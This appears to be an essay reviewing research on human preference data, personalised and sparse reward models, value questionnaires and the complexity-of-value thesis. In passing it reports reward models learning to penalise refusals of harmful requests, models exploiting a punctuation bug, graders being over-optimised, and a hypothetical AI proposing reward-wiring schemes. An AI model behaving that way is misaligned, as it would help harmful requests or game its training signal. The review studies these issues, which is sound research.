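*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studied seven public preference datasets. They include Arena, from the chatbot comparison site LMArena; Community Alignment and PRISM, whose participants discussed values with chatbots; HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness; and pairs of Reddit comments ranked by votes. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

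They turned each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained an SAE on these differences. Each SAE had only 32 latents, about four of which were active per comparison. A latent could be positive or negative, so one latent could show which response used more emoji.

GPT-5 wrote a description of each latent after reading five pairs that strongly activated it. A second model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if these judgements correlated with the latent's activity. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. In Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Community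 Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered it by 48.

To see how much the features explain together, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, which can use anything in the text. They also fitted a plain linear classifier to the full embeddings. The measure was AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These are the results for the five datasets they analysed most closely:

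| Dataset | Reward model, AUC | 32 features, AUC | Share of reward model's gain over guessing, full embeddings | Same share, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 98% | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 78% | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 78% | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 81% | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 51% | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 77% | 67% |

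On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the embeddings' gain. The code is sparse, with about four latents active per comparison. It is also low-dimensional, replacing 1,536 dimensions with 32.

The weights that predict people's choices are less sparse. In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 features with reliable descriptions had a significant effect on choices, compared with 7 of 22 in Arena. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, so smaller effects are detectable there. This is consistent with Gelman's claim that, with enough data, no coefficient turns out to be zero.

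Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing. A language model classified 60% of 5,000 explanations as mentioning at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. So the active features often match the reasons people give, but 40% of the explanations mentioned none of them.

### What the missing third may contain

Most of the missing third has little to do with sparsity, because the full embeddings already fall 23 percentage points short of the reward model's gain. The SAE loses another 10 points. Movva and colleagues report that a larger dictionary or more active latents improved prediction only slightly, so those 10 points may come from many small effects rather than a few missed features.

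The 23 points could partly reflect details that the embedding doesn't record, such as whether a claim is true. They could also reflect preferences that depend on the question. A linear classifier gives each property the same weight everywhere, but a joke may be welcome in a reply about party ideas and unwelcome in one about a bereavement. Adding the question to the embedding didn't consistently help, but the classifier was still linear. People could be using only a few criteria for each question, with the criteria changing between questions, and this method would miss much of that.

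A high percentage can also mean that the reward model itself didn't learn much. The features captured 93% of its gain on Arena, where its AUC was the lowest of the five, and the smallest shares on HH-RLHF and Reddit, where its AUC was highest. The reward model can miss things that matter to people, too. If two people disagree about the same pair, a model that doesn't know who is choosing must be wrong about one of them.

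### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. A preference is measurable only if the two responses being compared differ in the relevant property. If every response in a dataset is polite, people's choices can't show whether they care about politeness. An expressed preference is a measurable one that also predicts which response people choose.

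The first SAE step never uses people's choices, so the 32 features describe how the responses differ. Movva and colleagues say that 32 features are enough because pairs of chatbot responses differ in a small number of specific ways. The short list is therefore weak evidence that human preferences are simple, because it could have been just as short if the participants had cared about many more things.

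PRISM and Community Alignment show that the way responses are generated affects how they differ. Both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses independently from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, or discuss social justice.

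This matters most when developers train a model on the resulting reward. The model can start to produce responses that differ in ways the original pairs never did, and the data contain no information about how to score them. Developers can check for such gaps before paying anyone to label the pairs, because they need only the responses to find which preferences the pairs can measure.

Expressed preferences can be misleading too. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. Examples suggest that the topic was irrelevant to the request. One person asked how to build a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability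 even when someone asks about it.

### A few weights for each person

The models so far use one set of weights for everyone. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compact value model that gives each person their own weights. Its attributes are a few reward functions learned from everyone's choices. In the version tested, each function is a direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers. With eight shared directions, a new person needs only eight weights instead of their own direction of 4,096 numbers. This assumes that people's preferences are low-dimensional, but not that they are sparse.

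Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM participants, using fewer than four examples per person on average. A single reward model for everyone reached 61.0%. They also reported large gains on PersonalLLM, but its users are simulated mixtures of ten existing reward models, so their preferences are low-dimensional by construction.

The published accuracies turned out to be unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. When they reran the code, accuracy was about 98% with the bug and about 59% without it, which was no better than the original reward model.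 Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected their published figures.

With the bug, all the shared directions collapsed into the one that detects the punctuation. Someone counting the directions could have concluded that people's preferences vary along a single dimension.

### Do personal weights improve prediction?

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate what people share from how they differ. Each person's weights are the sum of a shared set and a personal adjustment. Weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe, so one person can reward a property that another penalises. Setting all the personal adjustments to zero shows how much they contribute.

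For 200 people in Community Alignment, the method predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, which was 64% accurate. The personal adjustments contributed nothing measurable to this gain, since removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, with a spread of about 0.2 points between runs. In PRISM, a person's own direction also did no better than that of another person chosen at random.

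The personal adjustments didn't help with new people either. For 60 people left out of the main training, the shared weights alone were right 66.6% of the time. Adding adjustments learned from five comparisons per person lowered this to 65.4%, and adjustments learned from 50 comparisons lowered it to 66.1%.

A method that can't detect personal differences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls. They created 60 artificial users with different tastes. On 37% of the response pairs, at least two of them made opposite choices. A user's own direction was then 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting that user's choices than another user's direction was.

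For the other control, they divided PRISM users into two groups and edited the embeddings so that the groups had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per user, so the method can find a large difference between people with as little data as PRISM provides.

But the planted difference was very large, half the length of the typical difference between two responses. If a typical difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component in any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length, so the planted difference was roughly 32 times larger than that. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, but the comparison suggests that we can learn little from the control about subtle differences in taste.

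### Why the personal weights may have added nothing

Movva and colleagues found at least some differences in what people want from a chatbot in the Community Alignment dataset, though these differences may be small. They estimated that 18% of participants preferred paragraphs to lists, while the average participant strongly preferred lists. Learning each person's own weight on this one feature from 16 of their conversations raised AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points.

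Eldagla and colleagues' test would probably have detected a gain of that size. The methods differed in several ways, including the embeddings, but it seems particularly relevant that Movva and colleagues adjusted a single feature they already knew divided people, while Eldagla and colleagues had to learn the shared directions and usually several weights per person. The sparsity assumption helps here because one well-chosen weight takes less data to estimate than eight unknown ones.

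Too little data is a plausible explanation for PRISM, but less so for Community Alignment, where the median person had 225 pairs. Testing only the 37 people with at least 250 pairs still produced no gain. However, the pairs aren't all separate judgements, because choosing one response out of four can produce up to three pairs.

Individual differences may also not correspond to fixed directions in the embedding. Eldagla and colleagues took their embeddings from a model trained to predict preferences in general, and that training may have discarded some of what people disagree about. A fixed direction can't describe someone who wants short answers about recipes and long ones about legal problems.

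The null result is therefore better evidence about this method than about people. Eldagla and colleagues say that weaker or differently encoded preferences could remain in the data. The result still undermines the claim that a few general-purpose weights, learned from a handful of choices, can capture an individual's preferences.

Even the direction that people share isn't a reliable list of what they value. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the scores computed from them had a correlation of 0.92. Each direction also predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. As in the examples from Bratsberg and colleagues, a direction can predict choices well even when the data don't identify its coefficients.

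### What sparsity costs in accuracy

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) builds sparsity into the reward model itself. It uses a mixture of experts, in which several small reward functions score a response and a router sets the weight of each one for a given prompt. Penalties push the router to rely on a few experts and the experts to behave differently from one another. However, each expert is still a dense direction in the model's activations.

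In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead placed an SAE inside a reward model, SARM, and computed the reward from the SAE's latents. The table compares these models and the method of Movva and colleagues with ordinary reward models that have a single dense output. The first five rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last from Zhang and colleagues.

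| Test | Compact model | Its score | Single dense reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit comments) | Sparse experts | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| preference-700K (mixed tasks) | Sparse experts | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| LMArena | Sparse experts | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| preference-700K | SARM | 75.7 | 83.5 |
| preference-700K | Features from Movva and colleagues' method | 60.4 | 83.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | SARM | 73.6 | 71.8 |

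A fairer test of how sparsity affects accuracy compares the sparse experts with the same architecture trained without the extra penalties. The penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on SHP and by about 1 point on each of the other two datasets. They did not lower accuracy with a larger Qwen model on preference-700K.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on SHP mainly to the router choosing poorly among the experts. In one run, the expert that received the most weight on academic questions was right on about 66% of them, while the expert associated with fiction was right on about 70%.

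The score of 60.4 improves on guessing by only about 31% as much as the dense model does. Preference-700K includes math and coding, which Movva and colleagues had removed from their own data. A short list of differences in style and content probably can't show which of two solutions to a math or coding problem is correct. Movva and colleagues suggest using a larger dictionary for more diverse data.

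Zhang and colleagues' method, SARM, seems to show on RewardBench 2 that an SAE can improve a reward model, but its larger model keeps 192 latents active, compared with about four in Movva and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues also kept training the layers below the SAE, so the network could learn to encode information in a form that the fixed latents could represent. The learned dictionary did help, since replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one reduced the score from 73.6 to 68.4.

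Sparsity may be more useful when labels are scarce. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 256 SAE directions whose latents separated good answers from bad ones, and trained a small network on them with about 1,000 labelled pairs. On narrow truthfulness and safety tasks, SparseRM matched or beat most of the fully trained reward models they tested. It uses an activation's position along all 256 directions, so its input is low-dimensional but dense.

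The sparse experts also adapted faster. Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which the preferred response depends on a stated attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 examples of an attribute, changing only the router's weights raised average accuracy from 46% to 72% for the sparse experts and from 44% to 53% for the ordinary mixture. These attributes are much clearer than most differences between people. On simulated users from PersonalLLM, the sparse experts gained 2.5 points, while the ordinary mixture lost 0.7.

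### Rare preferences, minorities and conflicts

Average accuracy barely changes when a model misses something rare. If a preference matters in one comparison in 1,000, predicting those comparisons perfectly instead of guessing raises accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy differed between runs by about four times that much in Eldagla and colleagues' main test. The rarest feature with a reliable description in Movva and colleagues' seven datasets appeared in about 1% of comparisons. A preference against helping someone plan a poisoning could be much rarer and still be more important than every preference about formatting.

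Serious errors can remain even in frequent features. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena and tested it on RewardBench 2. The model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions (guessing scores 25%) because Arena users tended to vote against refusals even when the alternative was harmful. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest raised the safety score to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other tests changed by no more than the margin of error. The researchers used the short list of features to identify which labels to change.

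A single set of weights also lets the majority's preferences override the minority's. Movva and colleagues' model assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, their estimates imply that about 10% of Community Alignment participants favoured responses that mentioned sustainability, although the average effect of mentioning it was strongly negative. Views on sustainability also differed by country and political leaning. Personal weights could represent such groups, but if a model has only a few shared directions, using one for a small group would improve overall accuracy very little. For example, a direction that raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for 1% of people would raise overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

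Preferences can also conflict between datasets, which creates a similar problem. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in Arena. Engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and fulfilling harmful requests lowered it by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Jokes and informal language helped in some datasets and hurt in others. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a reward with a single weight for refusal could end up with that weight near zero, even though people in each dataset had clear preferences.

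Some of this conflict may come from using too few factors. Many of the Arena examples that most strongly activated the refusal feature were requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, while the PKU-SafeRLHF features include advice on committing crimes and avoiding capture. Someone could want a chatbot to write the fiction but refuse to help with the crime, and a single weight for refusal can't represent both preferences.

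## Questionnaires and value theories: how many dimensions human values have

Psychologists usually ask people about their values directly, rather than inferring them from choices between chatbot responses. They write statements, called items, and ask many people how strongly they agree with each one. They then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. If people who value obedience also tend to value tradition, a single factor may account for both.

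Factor analysis can detect only differences between people. If everyone cares equally about not being tortured, their answers to a question about it won't vary, so no factor will represent it.

### How the items and the threshold set the count

Suppose a questionnaire has two items about loyalty to family and two about loyalty to country. Answers to the two family items correlate at 0.7, as do answers to the two country items, while answers to a family item and a country item correlate at 0.4. Each item contributes one unit of variance. Principal component analysis, a common first step, divides the four units into components of 2.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The first component is loyalty in general, and the second is the contrast between family and country. A popular rule keeps only components larger than 1, so it drops the second component and counts loyalty as a single value.

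If we add one more item of each kind, with the same correlations, the components become 3.6, 1.2 and four of 0.3. The same rule now keeps two components, so loyalty counts as two values even though people's views haven't changed.

The number of components also depends on how much of the variance the researcher wants to explain. With the original four items, explaining 60% takes one component, 80% takes two, and 90% takes three. Parallel analysis is a more careful method, because it keeps only components that explain more variance than those in random data of the same size. But no method can find a factor for concern about animals if none of the items mention animals.

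### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The list came from theory as well as data. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* explains that Schwartz treats values as responses to three universal requirements: people's biological needs, the need to agree on joint action, and the survival and welfare of groups. Schwartz's 1992 article reported tests in 20 countries, and *Basic human values and safety in geriatric organizations* reports that researchers have since validated the theory in more than 80 cultures.

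The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, the circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it into as many values as suit their purpose. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes how these 19 combine into four broader values along two dimensions: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence.

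We can therefore count two, four, ten or 19 dimensions in the same theory, depending on what we treat as a dimension. A circle lies in a plane, so if the circle described people perfectly, two numbers would predict which of the ten values a person ranks above the others. People don't fit the circle perfectly, so their ten scores contain more information than two numbers would.

The length of the questionnaire also limits how many values it can distinguish. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, lists versions with 21 to 57 items. The shortest has about two items for each of the ten values but only about one for each of the 19, so it would distinguish the 19 poorly.

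### Five moral foundations, or three, six or seven

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2011 Graham and colleagues tested it on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, with a 30-item questionnaire written to measure those five. They compared models with one to six factors, and the model with five correlated factors fitted best.

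The best model in *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) still fitted poorly by one of the usual standards. Its comparative fit index was 0.824, below the minimum of 0.95 that psychologists usually look for. The index compares a model with one in which all the items are unrelated, so 0.824 means that about 18% of the unrelated model's misfit remained. The fit was adequate by another common measure, RMSEA.

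In later studies, the fit index for five factors ranged from about 0.68 among students in Sweden, South Korea and Hungary to 0.94 in a large international project. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* also reports support for five factors across 30 societies. The analyses that reached 0.94 used only the half of the questionnaire in which people rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements. In the other half, people say whether they agree with particular judgements. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly once the model allowed for the two formats. Some of the poor fit therefore came from the format of the questions rather than the number of moral concerns.

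Other researchers have arrived at different numbers:

| Analysis | Items | Moral factors |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, 2011 | Original 30 | 5 |
| Harper and Rhodes, 2021 | Original 30 plus nine on liberty | 3 |
| Zakharin and Bates, 2021 | Original 30 | 7 |
| Curry and colleagues, 2019 | New items about cooperation | 7 |
| Atari and colleagues, 2023 | New items for a revised theory | 6 |

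Harper and Rhodes's three factors were traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Zakharin and Bates's 2024 *Correction* gives this three-factor model a fit index of 0.87, so it isn't clearly right either. Zakharin and Bates made their own model more complex until it fitted well. They split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, much as in the example above, and separated purity from sanctity. They also needed factors for political leaning and for a general tendency that may partly reflect people agreeing with whatever they read. The model then fitted four other datasets, with 9,225 people in total, so the good fit wasn't an accident of the first sample.

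Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping Morality with a Compass*, also found seven factors, but different ones. They theorize that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they wrote items about topics such as heroism and property but none about purity.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the original theory by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. They wrote 116 items and cut them in stages to 36, six for each of six foundations. At one stage they ran several parallel analyses, which suggested between five and seven factors depending on the settings, and then specified six. They also dropped items that fitted poorly or belonged to more than one factor. This is a sensible way to build a questionnaire that measures six things, but it discards some of the evidence that there might be a seventh. Wild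 et al. (2025) found the six foundations robust with the finished questionnaire, which shows that answers to these items have a stable structure, but not that answers to other items would have the same one.

### Ten scores and three viewpoints in AI research

AI researchers often use a list of values from psychology to compare models with people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 106 language models and about 95,000 participants in the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten values. The survey covers subjects such as religion, politics and the economy. The researchers marked each of 242 survey questions as counting for a value (+1), against it (−1) or neither (0). A person's score on each value was the sum of their answers, weighted by these marks. The models answered the same questions in 625 different contexts.

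Most of the models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other. Eleven of 21 representative models also varied less than the people of any single country.

This method assumes the number ten rather than deriving it from the answers. If each answer is a number, the scoring reduces 242 numbers to ten, so answers can change along at least 232 independent directions without changing any score. Someone who cares about religious ritual and someone who cares about family customs could get the same score for tradition. The scores are therefore better evidence of difference than of agreement, because groups with identical scores may have answered very differently. A developer who trained a model until its scores matched a country's would know little about the other 232 directions, and optimising for the scores can make the model worse on values they omit. Zhang and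 colleagues acknowledge that scales designed for people may miss features of a model's values.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, looked for shared viewpoints instead of separate values. They asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by how much priority each deserved, with a fixed number of places in each column. They correlated people instead of items, so each factor is a typical ranking of all 140 statements. They kept three factors, based on parallel analysis and a plot of the variance each factor explained. The first, Empathic Protection, was the closest match for 22 people, Civic Decency for eight, and Liberty & Accountability for five.

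These three viewpoints hardly changed when the researchers left out any one person. But the participants came from the researchers' personal networks and 31 of the 35 were under 35, so a different group might well have other viewpoints. The viewpoints also depend on the choice of statements. Concern for justice and the welfare of all people was the main value of 42 statements, while no statement had humility, stimulation or control over resources as its main value.

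Another problem is that the fixed columns required everyone to put eight statements under "extremely unacceptable", even if they agreed with all 140. This may explain why the bottom column for Empathic Protection includes the statement that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally.

### The reasons people give

Researchers can also let people justify their judgements in their own words and count the values they mention. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 judgements by commenters, and asked language models to judge the same dilemmas. A classifier found 3,783 different value expressions in the reasons that people and models gave.

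That figure greatly overstates the number of values, because many expressions were near-duplicates, such as "the emotional well-being of Michael" and "the emotional well-being of your brother". A clustering algorithm reduced them to 73 groups, which five annotators revised to 60. But 60 isn't a natural limit either, because the boundaries between values were very blurred. The clustering had a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

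Even so, a list of ten values would leave out most of what people mentioned. The ten most common values made up 35.2% of mentions by people but 81.6% of mentions by models. Autonomy alone accounted for 5.5% of people's mentions and 22.3% of models'. A researcher who studied only the models' reasoning could easily conclude that moral judgement is sparser than it is in people.

These results are compatible with the surveys because the two methods count different things. People may mention child welfare whenever a dilemma involves a child, without differing much in how strongly they care about it. Child welfare would then appear on the list of 60 but wouldn't produce a factor.

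### Predicting a judgement and knowing what someone would accept

A few factors can predict decisions well. In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied how a university committee chose graduate students. Using a weighted sum of three numbers (test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's college), the committee could have rejected 55% of the applicants without rejecting anyone it actually admitted.

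*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that even the weights often matter little. If someone gives one cue a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.5, a sum with equal weights has a correlation of 0.98 with that person's judgements on ordinary cases. But if a new option raises the first cue by 1 and lowers the second by 1.5, the person's own weights give +0.5 and equal weights give −0.5, so the simpler model treats an improvement as a loss.

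Using fewer cues can even improve predictions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues studied a rule called "take the best", which compares two options on the most reliable cue and uses the next cue only if there is a tie. In tests on 20 datasets, published in 1999, the rule used 2.4 cues on average and was right about 71% of new cases, while regression used 7.7 cues and was right about 68%. Those tests were about facts, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, but in 2003 Mandeep Dhami found a similar result for legal decisions. In two London courts, a short rule predicted bail decisions better than a rule that weighed all the relevant facts. The short rule relied on what the police, the prosecution and earlier courts had decided.

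Few magistrates would agree that bail should work by that rule. If the police began making requests at random, the rule's output would still match their requests, while a magistrate who noticed would probably stop following them. Similarly, the admissions formula would give a high score to an applicant with excellent forged grades. The committee cares about forgery, but forgery is so rare in past applications that a model can predict the committee's decisions without a weight for it.

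A model can predict people's judgements using only cues that accompanied what they cared about in the past. To know what someone would accept in a new case, we also need to know what they would say when those cues no longer accompany what they care about.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

The complexity-of-value thesis is the best-known argument that no short specification of human values would be good enough. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states the thesis in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. It claims that any goal with a short program would lead an AI system to do things we would find unacceptable.

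Three claims support it. The first is that human values contain many facts that don't follow from one another. Suppose we ask an AI system for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. After one correction it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another, a person living in a simulation. We then have to add that relationships should be real, and explain what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds information that the earlier ones didn't contain.

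The second claim is that no clever principle compresses these facts. One argument for this is that almost all long strings are incompressible. For example, fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes has a description of 990 bytes or less. But this count treats all strings as equally likely, and human values aren't a random string. The first million digits of π look random too, yet a short program produces them. The counting argument gives some reason to doubt any particular simple theory of value, but it doesn't prove that all such theories are false.

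The third claim is that value is fragile, so an AI system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The missing bytes could be the ones that require someone to be conscious to enjoy the result. The formal results on incomplete objectives suggest that whether this happens depends on which value is missing and how the remaining ones trade off.

The thesis allows indirect goals, such as learning what people want and then doing it. The instruction to learn people's values may be short even if a description of those values would be long.

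A commenter on the Arbital article objected that how complex human values are hardly matters for policy. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as many diamonds as possible, we still wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one formal definition of that goal. A reply argued that complexity also matters for modest tasks, such as having an AI system paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars. The reply seems only partly right to me, because an AI system with limited powers may need far less of the full specification of human values to paint cars safely.

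A newer objection is that large language models can already judge everyday moral questions about as well as a thoughtful person, so developers have a usable specification of human values that nobody had to write by hand. On this view, the specification's length matters less because it is already stored in the model's weights, and a training program can query it with little compute.

This weakens the practical worry that a good specification would be extremely hard to obtain, though it doesn't refute the thesis, since a description spread over billions of weights isn't short. How much it weakens the worry depends on how accurate the models are. Russo and colleagues compared how often people and models gave the verdict "acceptable", and found an average difference of 25 percentage points for GPT models. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed and about 34 points where people were evenly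 divided, because the models tended to give the same verdict every time. Prompts that listed the values people usually mention in similar dilemmas improved agreement by 64%, so the models could represent more of the range of human views than their default answers showed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Ordinary dilemmas are also an easier test than optimisation. A model used as a training target has to score answers correctly even when another system is searching for ones it scores too highly, and the language models that grade answers against rubrics often fail at this. A model can also predict what people value without acting on it.

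### Few dimensions and a long description

The surveys and the complexity-of-value thesis can both be right, because the surveys measure how people's values differ, while the thesis also covers the values people share. Similarly, a tailor can fit a suit with a dozen measurements because the differences in body shape that matter for a suit lie along a few main directions. Those measurements wouldn't be enough to build a body, since they leave out what people have in common, such as a heart and lungs.

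We can write one person's values in the same way:

V = V₀ + a₁D₁ + a₂D₂ + … + aₖDₖ

V₀ is what everyone shares, each D is a way in which people differ, and the a's are the person's scores. Factor analysis estimates k, the number of D's. The complexity-of-value thesis is about how many bits it takes to specify V₀ and the D's, and k can be small even if the number of bits is enormous. k can also be large when each person's values are simple. The 1,000 donors who each care about a different cause vary along 1,000 dimensions, but each donor's values have a short description if the causes are simple.

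In the sorting experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a single viewpoint counts as one factor but can take up to 404 bits to specify, because there are about 2⁴⁰⁴ ways to place 140 statements in the nine columns. Those bits are enough only for someone who already understands the statements, including words such as "dignity" and "exploit". Zheng and colleagues also asked language models to do the sorting, and two Qwen models gave practically the same ranking on every run. This left practically no variation for a factor analysis to explain, even though each model had a complete ranking of the 140 statements.

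The same distinction applies to the test proposed in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. If predictions of a person's answers stopped improving much after about 150 comparisons, that would be some evidence that k is small. But it wouldn't show that V₀ is simple, because a model could have learned V₀ from other people's answers before the first comparison.
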